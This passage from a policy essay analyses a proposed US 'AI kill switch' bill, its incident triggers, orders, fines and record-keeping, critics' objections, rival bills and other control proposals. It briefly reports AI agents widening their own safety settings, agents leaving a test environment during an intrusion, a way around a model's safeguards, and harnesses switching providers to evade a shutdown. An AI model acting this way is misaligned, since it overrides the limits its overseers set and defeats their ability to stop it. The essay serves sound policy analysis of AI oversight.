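Only the third requires harm. The loss-of-control definition includes a system that changes its own safety restrictions without authorisation. Agents in Dispach did something close to this when they widened their own settings to fulfil an ordinary request. If a covered model did the same for a customer, the company might have to report it to DHS within 15 days. A popular model could lead to many such reports.

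The trigger is narrow in another respect, because it excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Anadolu, the Turkish news agency, points out that the Hugging Face intrusion began in a test and might not have triggered the law. DHS could argue that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, which the agents had left. But the bill doesn't define "other structured testing", so the company could argue that the intrusion was still excluded under that term.

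The sponsors' other example, the Commerce Department's June 2026 restriction on exports of two Anthropic models, is also a poor match for the bill. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports Anthropic's explanation that Amazon researchers had found a way around one model's safeguards. Such a weakness is not clearly an incident under the bill, since the model need not have pursued any goal of its own.

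### Orders, appeals and fines

Before giving an order, the Secretary must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, though neither has a veto. The order must be proportionate to the incident. The company carries out the order on its own servers, notifies operators and users as far as practicable, and confirms to DHS that it has complied. DHS then verifies compliance by audit, inspection or other forensic review, and reports to Congress.

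The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order stays in force meanwhile. Under the House bill, the request is automatically denied if the Secretary doesn't decide within five days. The company also has 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., to review the order. The bill sets no expiry date for orders.

Fines run up to $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violations of the emergency provisions. A company that only just met the revenue test would earn about $1.4 million a day from its system, so the larger fine would be roughly 15 times its daily revenue. A much bigger company might be able to afford it.

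### Who could see the records

After an order, the company must preserve the model's weights and telemetry. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. Investigators can use them to run the model again, but the weights don't record what it did. Telemetry usually means the data a system reports about its own operation. The bill doesn't define the word, so it is unclear whether a company would have to keep records of every refused action and override.

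The duty to preserve also starts late. Suppose a company erases its logs after 30 days and learns of an intrusion on day 20. It can wait until day 35 to report the incident, and by then it may have erased the log without breaking this rule. Starting the duty when the company learns of the incident would fix most of this problem.

The bill would let DHS obtain the records by subpoena or during an audit. Congress would receive an account of the incident and the order, but not necessarily the records. The bill doesn't provide for affected parties to see the records. The company would have to notify the system's operators and users, but not the people the system harmed, and any non-public information that companies give DHS would be exempt from federal and state public-records laws.

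An injured person could still sue the company and ask the court for the company's copy, because the exemption covers public-records requests and doesn't mention lawsuits. The bill would help that person indirectly by making the company more likely to still have its copy.

### The objections

In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argues that companies would do only what the law required, creating "a sort of false baseline of safety", when they might otherwise compete to be safer. Knight Capital's review of its own controls offers some support for this, but Knight also failed to meet the rule that applied to it. Thierer doesn't show that AI companies compete on how well they can shut down their systems, and if they don't, a minimum standard would do little to weaken competition.

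He also doubts that the government could act fast enough to stop an intrusion. The July case supports his view, because OpenAI did not connect its agents to the attack until a week after it had ended, and DHS can't order a company to stop something that nobody has noticed.

Thierer's most serious objection is that officials could abuse a power to turn off an information system, and he raises free speech in particular. A provision he doesn't mention adds support to this objection. Companies would have to be able to suspend accounts that the Secretary identifies as posing a risk of breaking the law or even the company's terms of service, although the bill doesn't clearly authorise the Secretary to order such a suspension outside an emergency.

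Lisa Klaassen and Kevin Frazier (2026) object in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that lawmakers' plans leave it unclear who would use a kill switch, what it would turn off and when that would be justified. The Lieu and Moran bill is fairly clear about who would use it, but less clear about what it would turn off and when. One model can serve millions of customers, and an order prompted by a single agent could cut off all of them. The bill's only protection against this is the word "proportionate". When a shutdown would be justified depends heavily on how DHS decides that a goal was unintended.

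A shutdown may also fail to stop an agent. In USA Today's *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet*, Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, explains that the harness, the software that runs an agent, can switch to another company's model if the first is shut off. He concludes that only shutting down the whole internet would guarantee that the agent stops. That is true of a harness that runs in an unknown location and has accounts at several providers, but a company that runs both the model and the harness can stop them.

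CyberScoop's *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip’s mistakes*, an opinion piece, argues that mandatory kill switches would endanger critical infrastructure. The Clipper Chip was a 1990s encryption chip with built-in access for the American authorities. The comparison is imperfect because this bill would not give DHS direct access to a company's servers. But an intruder who took over the company's own controls could still do a lot of harm with them.

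### The sponsors' answer

Lieu (2026), in *AI is already too powerful*, argues that the government already shuts down AI models but does it badly. The Commerce Department's June order restricted access for foreign nationals, but Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time and had to suspend the models for everyone. Lieu says officials had no defined thresholds and no options between inaction and a worldwide shutdown. His bill is meant to add intermediate steps.

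This is a reasonable reply to the worry about abuse, since an order under the bill would have to be proportionate, would come with a report to Congress and could be challenged in court. But the bill doesn't limit the export powers that Commerce used, so a government could avoid those conditions by using the older law again. Lieu's article, published two months before Klaassen and Frazier's, doesn't address how broadly the bill defines loss of control.

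### The bill in late 2026

On 26 November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended. Otherwise it lapses in early January 2027 and would have to be reintroduced. By then Lieu will hold the fourth-highest post among House Democrats, who will have the majority. According to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), the bill will probably still be hard to pass, partly because President Trump has resisted anything that might hold the industry back.

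Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, has a rival bill that would let the companies decide when to use the switch. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul stopped an attempt to fast-track it on 16 September. Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software for analysing prescriptions. Kennedy's design avoids the danger of government abuse, but the companies making the decision would lose money for every hour their systems were off.

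The FRONTIER Act, another House bill, would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk", without waiting for an incident. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) also describes the Stop Rogue AI Act, announced in September. It comes closest of these bills to a rule about action logs, because it would have a federal standards agency write guidelines for tracking agents, verifying who built them and monitoring what they do.

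### Circuit breakers for markets of agents

The American bills that would stop AI systems target one company or one system at a time. In *Distributional AGI Safety* (December 2025), Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind consider the risks when many agents trade work with each other, even if no single agent is very capable. They propose tiered circuit breakers that would begin with rate limits on unusually fast agents and end with a general pause.

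Giving each agent its own token bucket does little to limit their combined activity. Only someone with authority over the whole market can limit the total, so the market's operator would be the natural choice to do it. The operator would probably also lift the pause and keep the record of trades. If it earns a fee on each trade, it has a reason to lift the pause early, and an outside regulator would be a safer choice for the top tier.

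The proposal is theoretical and does not include a test of the breakers on a working market. Stock exchanges are an encouraging precedent, but agents' actions lack the common unit that makes orders easy to add up.

### Fast action only when it can be undone

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (July 2026) would let AI systems act at machine speed only when taking reversible actions that people have approved beforehand. This largely removes the supervisor's five-minute problem. An agent could immediately disconnect a suspicious computer from a network, because someone can reconnect it later, but would have to wait for a person before deleting the computer's files.

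In most organisations, the operator would approve the set and so control the limit. Adding an action to the set lifts the limit for that action, so each addition should go in a separate log of staff changes, of the kind Horizon lacked.

Hossain and Mahmud's check and Khan's gate both blocked every forbidden action that reached them, which suggests that software can enforce a set like this. Neither experiment tested whether people choose the right actions for the set. Choosing them is harder than it looks because the same action, such as disconnecting a computer, may be reversible in an office but not in an operating theatre. Two reversible actions can also have a permanent effect together. An agent might make a private folder public and then private again, but a stranger could copy the files in between.

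### Dividing the log between developer and deployer

The Singapore Consensus, an international statement of research priorities in AI safety, sets no rate limit, but its 2026 edition divides logging duties between developers and deployers, or operators. This division matches where the evidence usually is, as in the example of Anna's closed account.

A split log is useful only if someone can combine its halves, which requires shared reference numbers and reliable clocks. Missing times in OpenAI's transcripts caused this kind of trouble for METR and Redwood's investigators. The consensus is a nonbinding recommendation. Splitting the log also leaves both halves with the two parties an injured person is most likely to sue.
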